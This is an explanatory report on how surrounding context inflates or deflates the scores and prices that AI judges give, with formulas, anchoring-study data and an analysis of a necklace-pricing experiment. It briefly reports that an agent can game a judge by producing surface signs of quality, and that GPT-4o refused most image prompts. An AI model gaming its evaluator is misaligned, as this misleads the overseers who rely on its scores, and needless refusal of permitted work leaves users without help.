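# Telling inflation from deflation when context shifts an AI judge's scores

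## How context moves an AI judge's score, and the words for it

An AI model that prices an object from a photograph can give a different price when only the object's surroundings change. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) showed photographs of one gold-tone necklace, bought online for $2.43, to several AI models. The four models that gave prices priced it 1.9 to 3.3 times higher when a person in formal dress wore it than when it lay flat with nobody in the picture.

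An *AI judge* is a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), whose task is to score, price, classify or approve an item. Most researchers write "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) repeats a common definition in which the model produces an evaluation, in any form, from input data and context. Setting up a judge takes little more than a prompt. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, supplies a question and a response, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10.

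AI judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, and strong ones have agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Much of their use is in AI development. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that evaluate other models from those that evaluate data, for instance by labelling it or filtering out noise. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) adds reward modelling, in which the judge's scores guide the training of another model. For more everyday uses, Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, lists code review, the moderation of user posts and the marking of exam answers, and Lee mentions resale listings, customs and insurance claims. Jergler (2026), in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?*, quotes a developer at Encircle, an insurance claims app, who says the firm's AI turns field data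 into roughly 1,000 scopes of repair work a day.

An AI judge may give a price, a number of points on a scale, or a yes or no, and a shift looks different in each. Prices have no upper limit, so a ratio describes a change in them well. A points scale has limits, so a response that already gets 10 out of 10 cannot score higher, however favorable the context. A single yes or no can stay the same while its probability changes, which is why Temkit asked each model about each item ten times per condition and compared the share of each answer.

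*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) describes pairwise preference, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, as the other usual form. A pairwise verdict doesn't show the direction of a context's effect, because a context that raises the judge's rating of response A and one that lowers its rating of response B can both lead the judge to pick A.

### Target, context and neutral baseline

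The *target* is the item under judgment. The *context* is everything else in the model's input apart from the task instructions, such as the room behind a necklace, the items the model judged earlier in the same conversation, or a score that someone else gave. Not every paper excludes the instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* writes a judgment as R = P(X, C), where X is the sample and C is the "evaluation context", a term broad enough to include the scoring rubric. This report leaves the instructions out because changing the rubric changes the question, and it isn't a bias for a judge to answer a different question differently.

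With the instructions fixed, write J(t, c) for the judgment that a model gives target t in context c. Saying that c raised or lowered the judgment requires something to compare it with. That is the *neutral baseline*, J(t, c₀): the same model's judgment of the same target with a context c₀ that favours neither direction. Lee's neutral context is the photograph of the necklace lying flat. Temkit's is a fresh conversation with no earlier items in it. The shift is then

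s = J(t, c) − J(t, c₀),

and *inflation* means that s is above zero, *deflation* that it is below. For prices one can divide instead of subtracting and ask whether the result is above or below 1.

"Inflation" also has a looser sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models sat the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o marked their answers. Its marks were uniformly higher than the human examining committee's, which the paper calls a significant inflation of scores. This inflation is relative to the human marks, and the context didn't change. If the committee was right, GPT-4o was too generous from the start, and that gap between the neutral baseline and the true value is *baseline error*. A judge can have baseline error without a context effect, and vice versa.

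### Up or down, toward or away

Inflation and deflation describe whether a judgment went up or down. Psychologists have long used a second pair of words for whether it moved toward the context or away from it. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), Sherif, Taub and Hovland had students sort weights into six categories, then do so again after lifting a heavier "anchor" weight. They called a shift toward the anchor *assimilation* and a shift away from it *contrast*, and measured both from the median judgment made without an anchor.

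Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, give an everyday example of each effect. A post at a prestigious research institution makes one's own work look better (assimilation), but comparing that work with the work of the Nobel laureate next door makes it look worse (contrast). They stress that the two words name only the direction of the shift, not the mental process behind it. It is useful to apply the words to AI judges in the same way. If we say that a model's price assimilated to an upscale setting, we mean that the setting pushed the price up, and we leave the reason open.

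Bless and Schwarz call an effect assimilation when a better context goes with a better judgment, and contrast when a better context goes with a worse one. Comparing two contexts is enough to establish either effect, without a neutral baseline. The older, stricter usage, which follows Sherif and colleagues, requires that baseline. Assimilation is then a shift from the baseline toward the context's own value, and contrast is a shift away from that value. Under the first definition, one label describes a pair of contexts, whereas under the second, each context has its own label and the two may differ.

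Call a context *high* if it stands high on the dimension under judgment and *low* if it stands low. An expensive-looking room is a high context for a price, and a scrapyard is a low one. The two distinctions then cross:

| | Judgment above the neutral baseline (inflation) | Judgment below the neutral baseline (deflation) |
|---|---|---|
| **High context** | Assimilation | Contrast |
| **Low context** | Contrast | Assimilation |

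Suppose a model prices a plain wooden chair at $100 against a white background. In a photograph of a designer showroom, the price might rise to $140 because the chair looks more like designer furniture, which is inflation by assimilation. It might instead fall to $80 because the chair looks shabby next to the other furniture, which is deflation by contrast. In a scrapyard, the price might fall to $70 because the chair looks more like scrap, which is deflation by assimilation. It might instead rise to $115 because the chair looks better than everything around it, which is inflation by contrast.

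Let v(c) be +1 for a high context and −1 for a low one. A shift s is assimilation when s × v(c) is positive and contrast when it is negative. Inflation and deflation depend on s alone, so the two pairs of words are not interchangeable. Someone selling the chair cares only about s, but someone predicting how the next photograph will change the price needs the product. If that photograph shows a scrapyard, "this model raises prices" predicts a higher price, while "this model pulls prices toward their surroundings" predicts a lower one.

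When the context includes a number, that number has to be classed as high or low relative to the baseline. Suppose a judge gives an essay 8 out of 10 when it sees the essay alone, and 7.5 when it also sees that another grader gave it 7. The 7 is low relative to the baseline of 8, and the judge's score moved toward it, so the shift is assimilation. Someone who compared the 7 with the midpoint of the scale would call it high and mislabel the drop as contrast.

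Some contexts have no place on the judged scale. For example, the input to a judge that labels answers safe or unsafe might include a notice about what the verdicts will be used for. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found that such notices shift verdicts from a neutral baseline, mostly toward leniency. On a safety scale, a lenient shift is inflation, and we can measure its size. But the notice is neither a safe answer nor an unsafe one, so v(c) is undefined. With no value for the verdict to move toward or away from, the shift is neither assimilation nor contrast.

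A notice that threatens models with low marks should not be labelled a low context just because it mentions low marks, since it reports no mark that any answer received. The label would also depend on phrasing. "Models with low marks will be shut down" and "only models with high marks will stay in service" can describe the same rule. If the first were a low context and the second a high one, an identical shift would be contrast under one wording and assimilation under the other. Bless and Schwarz's theory of human judgment does not obviously cover such a notice either, since under that theory people ignore information that is clearly unrelated to the task, such as a ringing doorbell. The notice also has no high and low versions to compare, so the direction of its effect can only be defined relative to a neutral baseline.

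### Why the direction matters

Suppose two hiring tools score video interviews out of 10, with a pass mark of 7. Each gives 8 to an applicant in a smart office and 6 to an equally good applicant in a cluttered kitchen. If the applicants sat against a plain wall instead, the first tool would give both of them 6 and the second would give both 8. If those baselines are right, the first tool overrates people in smart offices, so an unsuitable applicant passes, which mostly harms the employer. The second tool underrates people in kitchens, so a suitable applicant loses the job.

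The two tools also need opposite repairs. Taking two points off every smart-office score fixes the first tool, because both applicants then fail, as they should. The same change makes the second tool fail two applicants who should pass. In both tools the gap between office and kitchen disappears, so both results would satisfy a check for equal treatment alone.

The direction of a shift matters when a judgment is compared with a fixed threshold or directly sets an amount of money. It doesn't matter to an employer who simply takes the highest-ranked applicant. Only the gap counts there, so the employer will pick the person in the smart office with either tool. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the software company Workday must face claims that its AI-powered tools unlawfully weeded out job applicants. Whether or not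 a language model did the rating, the alleged harm is to people whom a tool rated too low. In insurance, errors in both directions do harm. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims firm, told Jergler that with the right prompts he could make an AI halve or triple the estimate for the same scope of work. This isn't strictly a context effect, because he did it through instructions, but the halved estimate leaves the policyholder short and the tripled one overcharges the insurer.

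*OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It plots the share of real successes each judge recognises against the share of real failures it catches. A large group of judges accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller group, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of judge one has. Two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks accepted as finished, and the paper suggests explicitly telling judges to verify completion. That seems sensible for a lenient judge, but it could easily make matters worse for one that already rejects too much. The paper measures errors against the truth, so one would need a neutral baseline to tell how much of any error comes from context. But the right remedy for a shift caused by context also depends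 on its direction.

Inflation is a particular worry because agents and people can exploit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which deals with agents that improve themselves against a judge's scores, points out that an optimiser can exploit a consistent direction of error. In one of its cases, the judge gave a codebase 4 out of 5 where a human expert gave 2, because it over-rewarded surface signs of quality such as tidy names and comments. An agent that learns to produce more of those signs will score better without writing better code. People can exploit context in the same way. If formal dress inflates a price, sellers will eventually photograph their necklaces on someone in a blazer. Sellers lose out if a scrapyard background deflates the price and they don't know this or can't take the picture elsewhere.

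A correct diagnosis of one judge may not apply to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also describes a judge that was far too harsh. It failed an agent for not flagging a stray fragment of punctuation, and the human reviewer complained that it had put a cosmetic typo above a three-year commercial lock-in. The same added context can also move different judges' scores in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated identical answers on a five-point scale with and without seeing what other AI agents had said. Seeing those messages raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would bring some judges closer to their baselines and move others further away.

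## Why comparing a high context with a low one cannot locate the shift

Many experiments on context compare only a high condition with a low one. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, some respondents were first asked whether the United Nations had more or fewer than 65 African countries, and others were asked the same question with the number 12. Everyone then estimated the actual number. The estimates averaged 48.22 after the high number and 26.36 after the low one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) defines it as the influence of a number, the anchor, that leaves a judgment too close to that number. Anchoring is therefore a form of assimilation.

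The gap of nearly 22 countries shows that the anchors affected people's answers, but not which anchor did so. If people who saw no number would have said about 26, only the 65 had an effect, and it raised the estimates. If they would have said about 48, only the 12 had an effect, and it lowered them.

Knowing the right answer doesn't show which way each anchor moved the estimates. The United Nations has 54 African member states, so both averages are too low. Both anchors may have lowered the estimates, but people might well guess too low without any anchor. Only a third group that saw no anchor could reveal this baseline error.

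### The baseline cancels

Write H for the judgment in the high context, L for the judgment in the low context and N for the neutral baseline. Call U = H − N the upper shift and D = N − L the lower shift. U is positive when the high context raises the judgment, and D is positive when the low context lowers it. Adding them gives

H − L = (H − N) + (N − L) = U + D.

The baseline N appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and any baseline is compatible with the same H − L. Collecting more judgments in the two contexts measures the sum more precisely but doesn't help separate it into its parts.

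The first two rows of this table show the hiring tools from the previous section, which scored applicants in a smart office and a cluttered kitchen. The other two rows show invented judges with the same pair of scores.

| Pattern | H (office) | L (kitchen) | N (plain wall) | U | D | H − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inflation | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All deflation | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
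| Equal split | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both contexts raise the score | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Two of the four models that priced Lee's necklace showed the pattern in the last row, giving higher prices in both the formal and the recycling-yard photographs than in the neutral one.

With a gap of two points, U and D add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. This means at least one context pulled the score toward itself by at least half the gap, which rules out a judge with no context effect and a judge that shows contrast on both sides. But on a scale from 1 to 10, with H at 8, the upper shift could still be anything from −2 to 7.

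### The possible sign patterns

U and D can each be positive, zero or negative, so there are nine patterns. The table assumes that the high context is above the baseline on the judged dimension and the low context is below it.

| U | D | High context | Low context | H − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Inflation, assimilation | Deflation, assimilation | Positive |
| + | 0 | Inflation, assimilation | No shift | Positive |
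| 0 | + | No shift | Deflation, assimilation | Positive |
| + | − | Inflation, assimilation | Inflation, contrast | Positive, zero or negative |
| − | + | Deflation, contrast | Deflation, assimilation | Positive, zero or negative |
| − | 0 | Deflation, contrast | No shift | Negative |
| 0 | − | No shift | Inflation, contrast | Negative |
| − | − | Deflation, contrast | Inflation, contrast | Negative |
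| 0 | 0 | No shift | No shift | Zero |

When U and D have opposite signs, both contexts push the judgment the same way, and the gap shows only the difference in strength between the two pushes. If they are equally strong, the gap is zero. Suppose a hiring tool gives the same applicant 8 in an office, 8 in a kitchen and 6 against a plain wall. U is 2, D is −2, and their sum is 0, so an auditor who compares offices with kitchens will find nothing wrong. Yet with a pass mark of 7, the applicant passes in either room and fails against the wall, which puts applicants who blur their background at a disadvantage.

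### Prices and logarithms

For prices it is usually better to compare ratios, and logarithms turn ratios into sums:

log(H/L) = log(H/N) + log(N/L).

The baseline cancels here too. Suppose a model prices the wooden chair from the previous section at $100 against a white background, $140 in the showroom and $70 in the scrapyard. The high-low ratio is 140/70 = 2, which is the product of 1.40 (140/100) and 1.43 (100/70). In natural logarithms, this is 0.336 + 0.357 = 0.693.

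The showroom moved the price by $40 and the scrapyard moved it by $30, so the showroom had the larger effect in dollars. In ratios, the scrapyard had a slightly larger effect. Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different questions, and an analyst should choose one before looking at the data. A seller who wants to know how much money a photograph gains or loses needs dollars. Someone comparing the chair with a $3,000 table probably needs ratios. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether each price is above or below $100, so the directions of the two shifts are safer to report than their relative sizes.

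### Half the gap and the common shift

The same three judgments can be described in another way, which separates what distinguishes the two contexts from what they have in common. Half the high-low gap is

g = (H − L)/2,

and the *common shift* is the distance from the baseline to the midpoint of the two judgments:

m = (H + L)/2 − N.

Then H = N + m + g and L = N + m − g. Both judgments move by m, and g moves them apart. The earlier quantities become U = m + g and D = g − m.

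All four judges in the first table have g = 1. Their common shifts, m, are 1 for all inflation, −1 for all deflation, 0 for the equal split and 2 for the judge that scores both rooms above the plain wall. Since UD = g² − m², the two contexts push scores in the same direction exactly when the common shift is larger than half the gap, g, in absolute value. The judge with a baseline of 5 meets this condition, with m = 2 and g = 1.

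An experiment without a baseline can measure g, which is enough to show that it matters which of the two contexts the judge sees, but it can't measure m. Even with a baseline, a common shift doesn't establish a presence effect, which is a shift that comes from having any room in the picture. The all-inflation judge has a common shift of 1 only because the office raised one of the two scores, and with it the midpoint. The kitchen had no effect. A presence effect of 1 combined with a content effect of equal strength in each direction would produce the same three scores, so telling these explanations apart takes at least one more context, such as an ordinary room that is neither smart nor cluttered.

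A common shift of zero also doesn't mean that context had no effect. The equal-split judge has a common shift of zero, and so does a judge with equal contrast on both sides. The common shift also depends on the scale. The midpoint of the chair's two prices is $105, which gives a common shift of +$5. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is the geometric mean, about $99, so the common shift is slightly negative. Because U and D are so close to equal, even the sign of m isn't robust.

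### What a third group reveals

Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, ran anchoring experiments with a group that saw no anchor. In the first, 608 online participants estimated the price of an average new small city car. One group first considered whether an average new car cost more or less than $100,000, a second group considered the same question with $1,000, and a third made the estimate without a prior question. In another experiment, people estimated New York's average winter or summer temperature. Some of them first considered whether its average *annual* temperature was above or below an anchor, which was either 102 °F or −4 °F. The averages in the table leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the answers.

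| Estimate | High anchor (H) | No anchor (N) | Low anchor (L) | H − L | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small city car | $21,354 | $17,157 | $17,923 | $3,431 | $4,197 | −$766 |
| Winter temperature | 35.1 °F | 29.5 °F | 30.4 °F | 4.7 °F | 5.6 °F | −0.9 °F |
| Summer temperature | 81.5 °F | 82.7 °F | 78.4 °F | 3.1 °F | −1.2 °F | 4.3 °F |

All three rows show a positive gap, so without the middle group they would look like the same effect. Comparison with the middle group shows that the high anchor inflated the car and winter estimates, while the low anchor deflated the summer estimates. The difference between the seasons is striking because both used the same two anchor questions and only the target changed.

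The smaller shift in each row (−$766, −0.9 °F and −1.2 °F) was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data don't establish that both anchors shifted estimates in the same direction. For the low car anchor, Bahník and Strack report a Bayes factor of 0.05, which means the results were about twenty times more likely if the anchor had no effect than if it had the effect being tested.

They needed the third group because their hypothesis was about one side of the gap. They expected an anchor to have no effect if it brought to mind only what people would think of anyway. For example, a question about cars costing $1,000 makes people think of small, cheap cars, but they would think of those anyway when asked the price of a small city car. A further experiment gave evidence that the ineffective anchors didn't fail simply because they were closer to people's usual answers. In that experiment,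 102 °F did raise summer estimates, to 85.5 °F from 82.2 °F with no anchor, when the preceding question was about summer and not the whole year.

### The anchoring index

The psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a standard measure of anchoring in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), they tested 156 students at Berkeley. A *calibration group* of 53 estimated 15 uncertain quantities without an anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for the other 103 students. These students said whether each quantity was higher or lower than the anchor, then estimated it.

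With A_H and A_L for the two anchors, and H and L for the median estimates that followed them, the *anchoring index* is

AI = (H − L)/(A_H − A_L).

It is 0 if the anchors made no difference to each other's estimates and 1 if the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. The baseline has cancelled again. Zong and Guo (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*, also set out a separate index for each anchor, using the median N of a group without one:

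AI_high = (H − N)/(A_H − N) and AI_low = (L − N)/(A_L − N).

Each gives the fraction of the distance from the baseline to the anchor that the estimate covered. A negative value means contrast. When N lies between the anchors, the overall index is a weighted average of these two,

AI = w × AI_high + (1 − w) × AI_low, where w = (A_H − N)/(A_H − A_L),

so the anchor further from the baseline counts for more. Bahník and Strack's car prices show how much this can hide. Using their trimmed averages in place of medians, the high index is 0.051, the low index is −0.047 and the overall index is 0.035. The overall figure suggests weak anchoring, and one can't see from it that the two separate figures have opposite signs. The high anchor dominates because $100,000 was about five times as far from the baseline as $1,000.

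Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, report an average index of 0.61 for a large online experiment. That figure could come from two anchors that each pulled estimates about 60% of the way toward the anchor. If the anchors were equally far from the baseline, it could also come from one that pulled estimates all the way and another that pulled them about a fifth of the way. Jacowitz and Kahneman could tell such cases apart because the calibration group supplied the baseline, N, and they found that high anchors had the larger effect.

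That group also let them locate the shift in the higher-or-lower answers. The anchors were chosen so that 15% of the group's estimates lay below the low anchor and 15% above the high one, which gave each anchor its own baseline. Chapman and Johnson report that in the anchored group, much more than 15% called the quantity lower than the low anchor, or higher than the high one. The same method would suit an AI judge that only approves or rejects, since its approval rate in each context can be compared with its rate in a neutral one.

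Zong and Guo applied the index to prices. In a Huawei shop in Chengdu, 240 customers tried three products and estimated their prices after a high anchor of about twice the real price, a low one of about half, or none. The overall indices were 0.784 for virtual-reality glasses, 0.818 for a smart scale and 0.477 for a headset. The paper's separate indices for the high and low anchors should show which had more effect, but they don't fit these totals. For the glasses, they are 0.542 (high) and 0.423 (low) among men, and 0.614 and 0.559 among women. A weighted average can't exceed all of its components, so the 0.784 must rest on a different baseline, different anchor values or a different way of averaging. The totals are evidence of anchoring, but its direction remains uncertain.

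Researchers have also applied the index to language models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a logarithmic version. Models estimated factual quantities after seeing either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt said these numbers came from an unrelated random-number generator. The small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.946. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times those after the low one, and copying both anchors would have given a ratio of 2.25. When the model had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.338. Jhang also collected estimates without any anchor, but the index doesn't use them, so it can't show whether asking for five estimates weakened the effect of the high anchor, the low anchor or both.

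Jhang placed the anchors around the true value, whereas Jacowitz and Kahneman placed theirs around the unaided estimates. Since an anchor counts as high or low relative to the baseline, both of Jhang's anchors are low for a model whose unaided estimate is more than 1.5 times the true value. The separate indices are still correct in this case. If a model's estimate is 200 with no anchor and 180 after an anchor of 150, its index is (180 − 200)/(150 − 200) = 0.4, and a positive index indicates assimilation.

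Even a study with a baseline can use measures that don't show the direction of a shift. Yasseri and Reher recorded about 13,000 predictions of things like flight times and share prices by 549 players of a mobile game. Everyone saw one hint, and players could unlock a second, which was either a high or a low past value. The main measure of anchoring is the absolute difference between the high and low groups' medians, divided by the spread of the control group's answers. It doesn't use the control group's median. A second measure compares each player's prediction with that median, but also as an absolute difference, so predictions equally far above and below it get the same score.

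Recovering U and D from the raw data would only partly solve the problem. Players got the high or low hint at random, but the control group consisted of players who had not unlocked a second hint. If these players differed from the others, that difference would be mixed into both shifts. An experimenter can avoid this self-selection by running an AI judge in every condition, but the problem may return if the judge refuses to answer more often in one context than in another.

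### Errors in the baseline and how many judgments to collect

Because U and D share N, an error in N affects them in opposite ways. If the measured baseline happens to be too low, it exaggerates the upper shift and understates the lower one by the same amount. Suppose a judge scores one target n times in each of the three conditions, or *arms*, and that the scores are independent with variance s². Each arm's average has variance s²/n. Then

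Var(U) = Var(D) = 2s²/n and Cov(U, D) = −s²/n,

a correlation of −½. The covariance is negative because N enters U with a minus sign and D with a plus sign.

A small error in the baseline average can easily make an equal split look like one-sided inflation. Take a judge whose true shifts are U = 1 and D = 1, with s = 2 and 50 scores per arm. The standard error of each shift is 0.4, and that of the baseline average is 0.28. Suppose the baseline comes out 0.3 too low, an error of about one standard error, and the other two averages are exact. The measured shifts are then 1.3 and 0.7, which are 3.25 and 1.75 standard errors from zero, so at the usual 5% level the inflation is significant and the deflation isn't. Someone might conclude that the judge only inflates. But the difference between the two shifts is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.69, so the data give no good reason to think they differ.

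An analyst therefore needs to test U and D separately, since a test of H − L examines only their sum. To claim that one side is stronger, the analyst also needs to test U − D, which is twice the common shift. To claim that a context had no effect, the analyst needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any shift that would matter in practice, because a nonsignificant shift is not sufficient evidence.

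Bahník and Strack compared the two sides directly by fitting a model that let the high and low anchors pull with different strengths, each measured as a fraction of the anchor's distance from the baseline. Allowing different strengths improved the fit for car prices (p = .03) and summer temperatures (p = .05), but not for winter temperatures (p = .61). The claim of a one-sided effect is therefore weaker for winter, even though only one anchor's shift was significant there too. They tested proportional pull rather than raw shifts, which matters for winter because 102 °F was over twice as far from the baseline as −4 °F.

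The common shift is harder to measure than the gap. With n judgments in each arm, half the gap has variance s²/(2n), while the common shift has variance 3s²/(2n), so measuring the common shift as precisely as half the gap takes three times as many judgments per arm. An experimenter who cares only about the gap can measure it most precisely by leaving out the baseline and dividing all the judgments between H and L, which helps explain why two-condition designs are so common.

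To estimate U and D, the baseline should get more judgments than either context because both comparisons use it. If the baseline gets n₀ judgments and each context gets n, each shift has variance s²(1/n + 1/n₀), and the total number of judgments is 2n + n₀. Adding one judgment to each context lowers the variance of each shift by about s²/n², while adding two to the baseline lowers it by about 2s²/n₀². These gains are equal at the best allocation, so n₀ = √2 × n, or about 1.4n. With 300 judgments in total, the baseline gets about 124 and each context about 88.

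With two contexts, giving the baseline √2 times as many judgments as each context lowers the variance of each shift by only about 3% compared with three arms of 100. The benefit grows when more contexts share one baseline, because the best ratio for k contexts is √k. With ten contexts and 1,100 judgments, giving the baseline about 264 and each context about 84 lowers the variance by about 21% compared with equal arms. Statisticians call this a many-to-one comparison and usually use Dunnett's test, which allows for the number of comparisons and for the errors they share through the baseline. If the common shift is the main interest, the baseline should have half of all judgments, twice as many as each of two contexts.

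These ratios assume that scores vary equally in every arm. If the judge's neutral scores have standard deviation s₀ and its scores in context have s, the best ratio becomes √k × s₀/s, so a judge that gives nearly the same neutral score every time needs fewer baseline runs. Repeated runs on one photograph measure only the variation between runs, so a claim about offices and kitchens in general requires testing many different offices and kitchens. If the plain wall itself makes applicants look worse, more runs will not correct that bias.

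## One necklace in four photographs: the same kind of ratio with different causes

Lee's necklace experiment includes a neutral photograph, so its ratios can be split into an upper and a lower shift. Lee wears the chain in three of the photographs: in formal clothes against a wood-panelled wall, at a party, and in casual clothes in a recycling yard. The neutral one shows the chain lying flat. The experiment ran 1,164 sessions across six models, about ten for each combination of model and condition. Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 gave usable prices from the photographs. GPT-4o refused 79% of the image prompts, and the sixth model received only text.

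Lee summarised each set of prices by its geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the prices and converting the result back to dollars. One very high price distorts this figure less than it would an ordinary average. Lee measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the collected sessions and records how much the results vary.

### Splitting the four ratios

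The dollar prices in this table are to the nearest dollar. Those for Claude and Kimi follow from Lee's ratios and the $2.43 receipt.

| Model | Flat | Formal | Yard | Formal/flat | Yard/flat | Formal/yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $19 | $63 | $19 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 3.32 |
| Kimi K3 | $45 | $104 | $29 | 2.28 | 0.64 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 | $31 | $61 | $46 | 1.96 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33 | $62 | $50 | 1.87 | 1.52 | 1.23 |

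Claude and Kimi have similar high-low ratios, 3.32 and 3.57, but the ratios have different causes. Claude's ratio is almost entirely inflation, because Claude more than tripled its price for the formal photograph and didn't change it for the scrapyard one. Kimi raised its price for the formal photograph and lowered it for the scrapyard one. In natural logarithms, Kimi's two shifts are 0.82 and 0.45, so inflation makes up about 65% of the gap and deflation 35%. In dollars, the shifts are $58 up and $16 down, a split of 78% to 22%. A seller who photographs the necklace in a scrapyard would lose about a third of the price with Kimi and nothing with Claude.

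Only GPT-5.6 and Grok raised the price in both settings, by about 50% even in the yard. The smaller increase cancelled much of the larger one in the high-low ratio, so these two models look the least sensitive to setting, with ratios of only 1.33 and 1.23. Claude's ratio is 2.7 times Grok's, although Claude is the model whose price didn't change in the yard.

Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok all priced the necklace in the formal photograph at between $61 and $63. Claude's formal-to-flat ratio is much higher than the other two only because its flat price is the lowest. A difference between two models' ratios may therefore come from how they price the plain necklace rather than how they respond to the blazer.

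The formal price differs from the flat price at p < 0.01 in all four models, but Grok's formal and yard prices do not differ significantly. Each model's pattern depends mostly on its yard-to-flat ratio, and we can estimate a rough interval for Claude's. Lee gives a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.91 for the proportional change in Claude's formal-to-yard ratio under an instruction to ignore the setting. That figure combines four sets of sessions, while a yard-to-flat ratio combines two. If the sets are all about equally noisy, Claude's yard-to-flat ratio of 0.99 has an interval of roughly 0.88 to 1.12. This allows a modest shift in either direction, but not a fall like Kimi's 36%. With the same precision, Grok's formal-to-yard ratio of 1.23 would have been significant, so Grok's prices must vary more from session to session. Its yard-to-flat ratio of 1.52 is therefore less certain too.

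Lee calls the results descriptive. The study was not preregistered, and Lee did not correct for the number of tests, which matters with so many models, photographs and prompts to compare.

### Baseline error and the receipt

Kimi's formal price is about 43 times what the necklace cost. It would be easy to report this as the effect of the outfit, but most of it is already there when the necklace lies flat. The total error is a product of two factors:

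formal/receipt = (flat/receipt) × (formal/flat).

For Kimi this is 18.7 × 2.28, or about 43. The 18.7 is baseline error, and only the 2.28 is a context effect. Lee makes the same point and recommends reporting context effects relative to each model's own neutral condition.

The other three models' formal prices are all about 25 or 26 times the receipt, so by that measure they are about equally wrong. Each ratio is the model's baseline error multiplied by its response to formal dress: 7.8 × 3.30 for Claude, 12.8 × 1.96 for GPT-5.6, and 13.6 × 1.87 for Grok. Claude has the smallest baseline error of the four models and the largest response to formal dress.

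The two factors also need separate corrections. Suppose a developer divides all of Kimi's prices by 18.7. Kimi's price for the flat photograph is then $2.43, which is correct, but its price for the formal one is $5.54, still 2.28 times the correct price. Removing only the context effect would leave Kimi pricing a $2.43 necklace at $45 in every setting.

A deflated price can also be closer to the truth than the baseline. The yard lowered Kimi's price from $45 to $29, or from 18.7 times the receipt price to 12 times, so correcting the deflation would increase the error.

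All this treats the receipt as the true value, but it may not be the right standard. The $2.43 is what one buyer paid one online seller. A photograph doesn't show a discount, a wholesale source or the thickness of the plating, so even an excellent appraiser might name a higher figure. An item can also have several legitimate prices. The IRS (2025), the US tax agency, distinguishes the insured value of a piece of jewelry from its fair market value, because an insurer's appraisal reflects the cost of replacing the piece, not what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A typical shop price and a resale price may both be reasonable answers from a model, but their baseline errors against the same receipt will differ.

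Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, tested more directly whether sale prices are a good standard for judging images. They took 1,596 art prints that had sold at auction for between €10 and €395, arranged them in sets of six, and had people rank each set without seeing the prices. In about three-quarters of the pairs within a set, both prints had sold for the same amount. Most of the annotators preferred the more expensive print in only 34.7% of the pairs with different prices. That is worse than guessing, possibly because every set appeared in ascending order of price and the annotators tended to prefer the earlier pictures, so the exact percentage isn't reliable. Still, an item's sale price depends partly on provenance, demand and competition, which can't be seen in a picture of it.

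The choice of standard doesn't change the context effect, because dividing the formal price and the flat price by the same true value leaves their ratio unchanged. If a fair price for a necklace that looks like this one were $20, Claude's flat price would be about right and Kimi's would be a little more than double the fair price, but their ratios would still be 3.30 and 2.28. Whether formal dress is legitimate evidence of a higher price is a separate question, and a receipt can't settle it.

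### The missing photograph of a plainly dressed wearer

The flat photograph has a different setting from the other three and is the only one without a person. Lee attributes Grok's higher formal price largely to the presence of a person and not to the clothing, and Grok's similar prices in the formal and yard photographs fit that explanation. But the study has no photograph of the same wearer in ordinary clothes against a plain wall, so it can't isolate the effect of a wearer.

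Suppose the wearer multiplies the price by P, formal dress and the panelled wall multiply it by F, and the yard and casual clothes multiply it by Y. The experiment measures only P × F and P × Y. For GPT-5.6 these are 1.96 and 1.47, and several quite different accounts fit:

| P (wearer) | F (formal setting) | Y (yard) | What the settings do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Formal setting inflates, yard has no effect |
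| 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Yard deflates, formal setting has no effect |
| 1.70 | 1.15 | 0.87 | Formal setting inflates, yard deflates |
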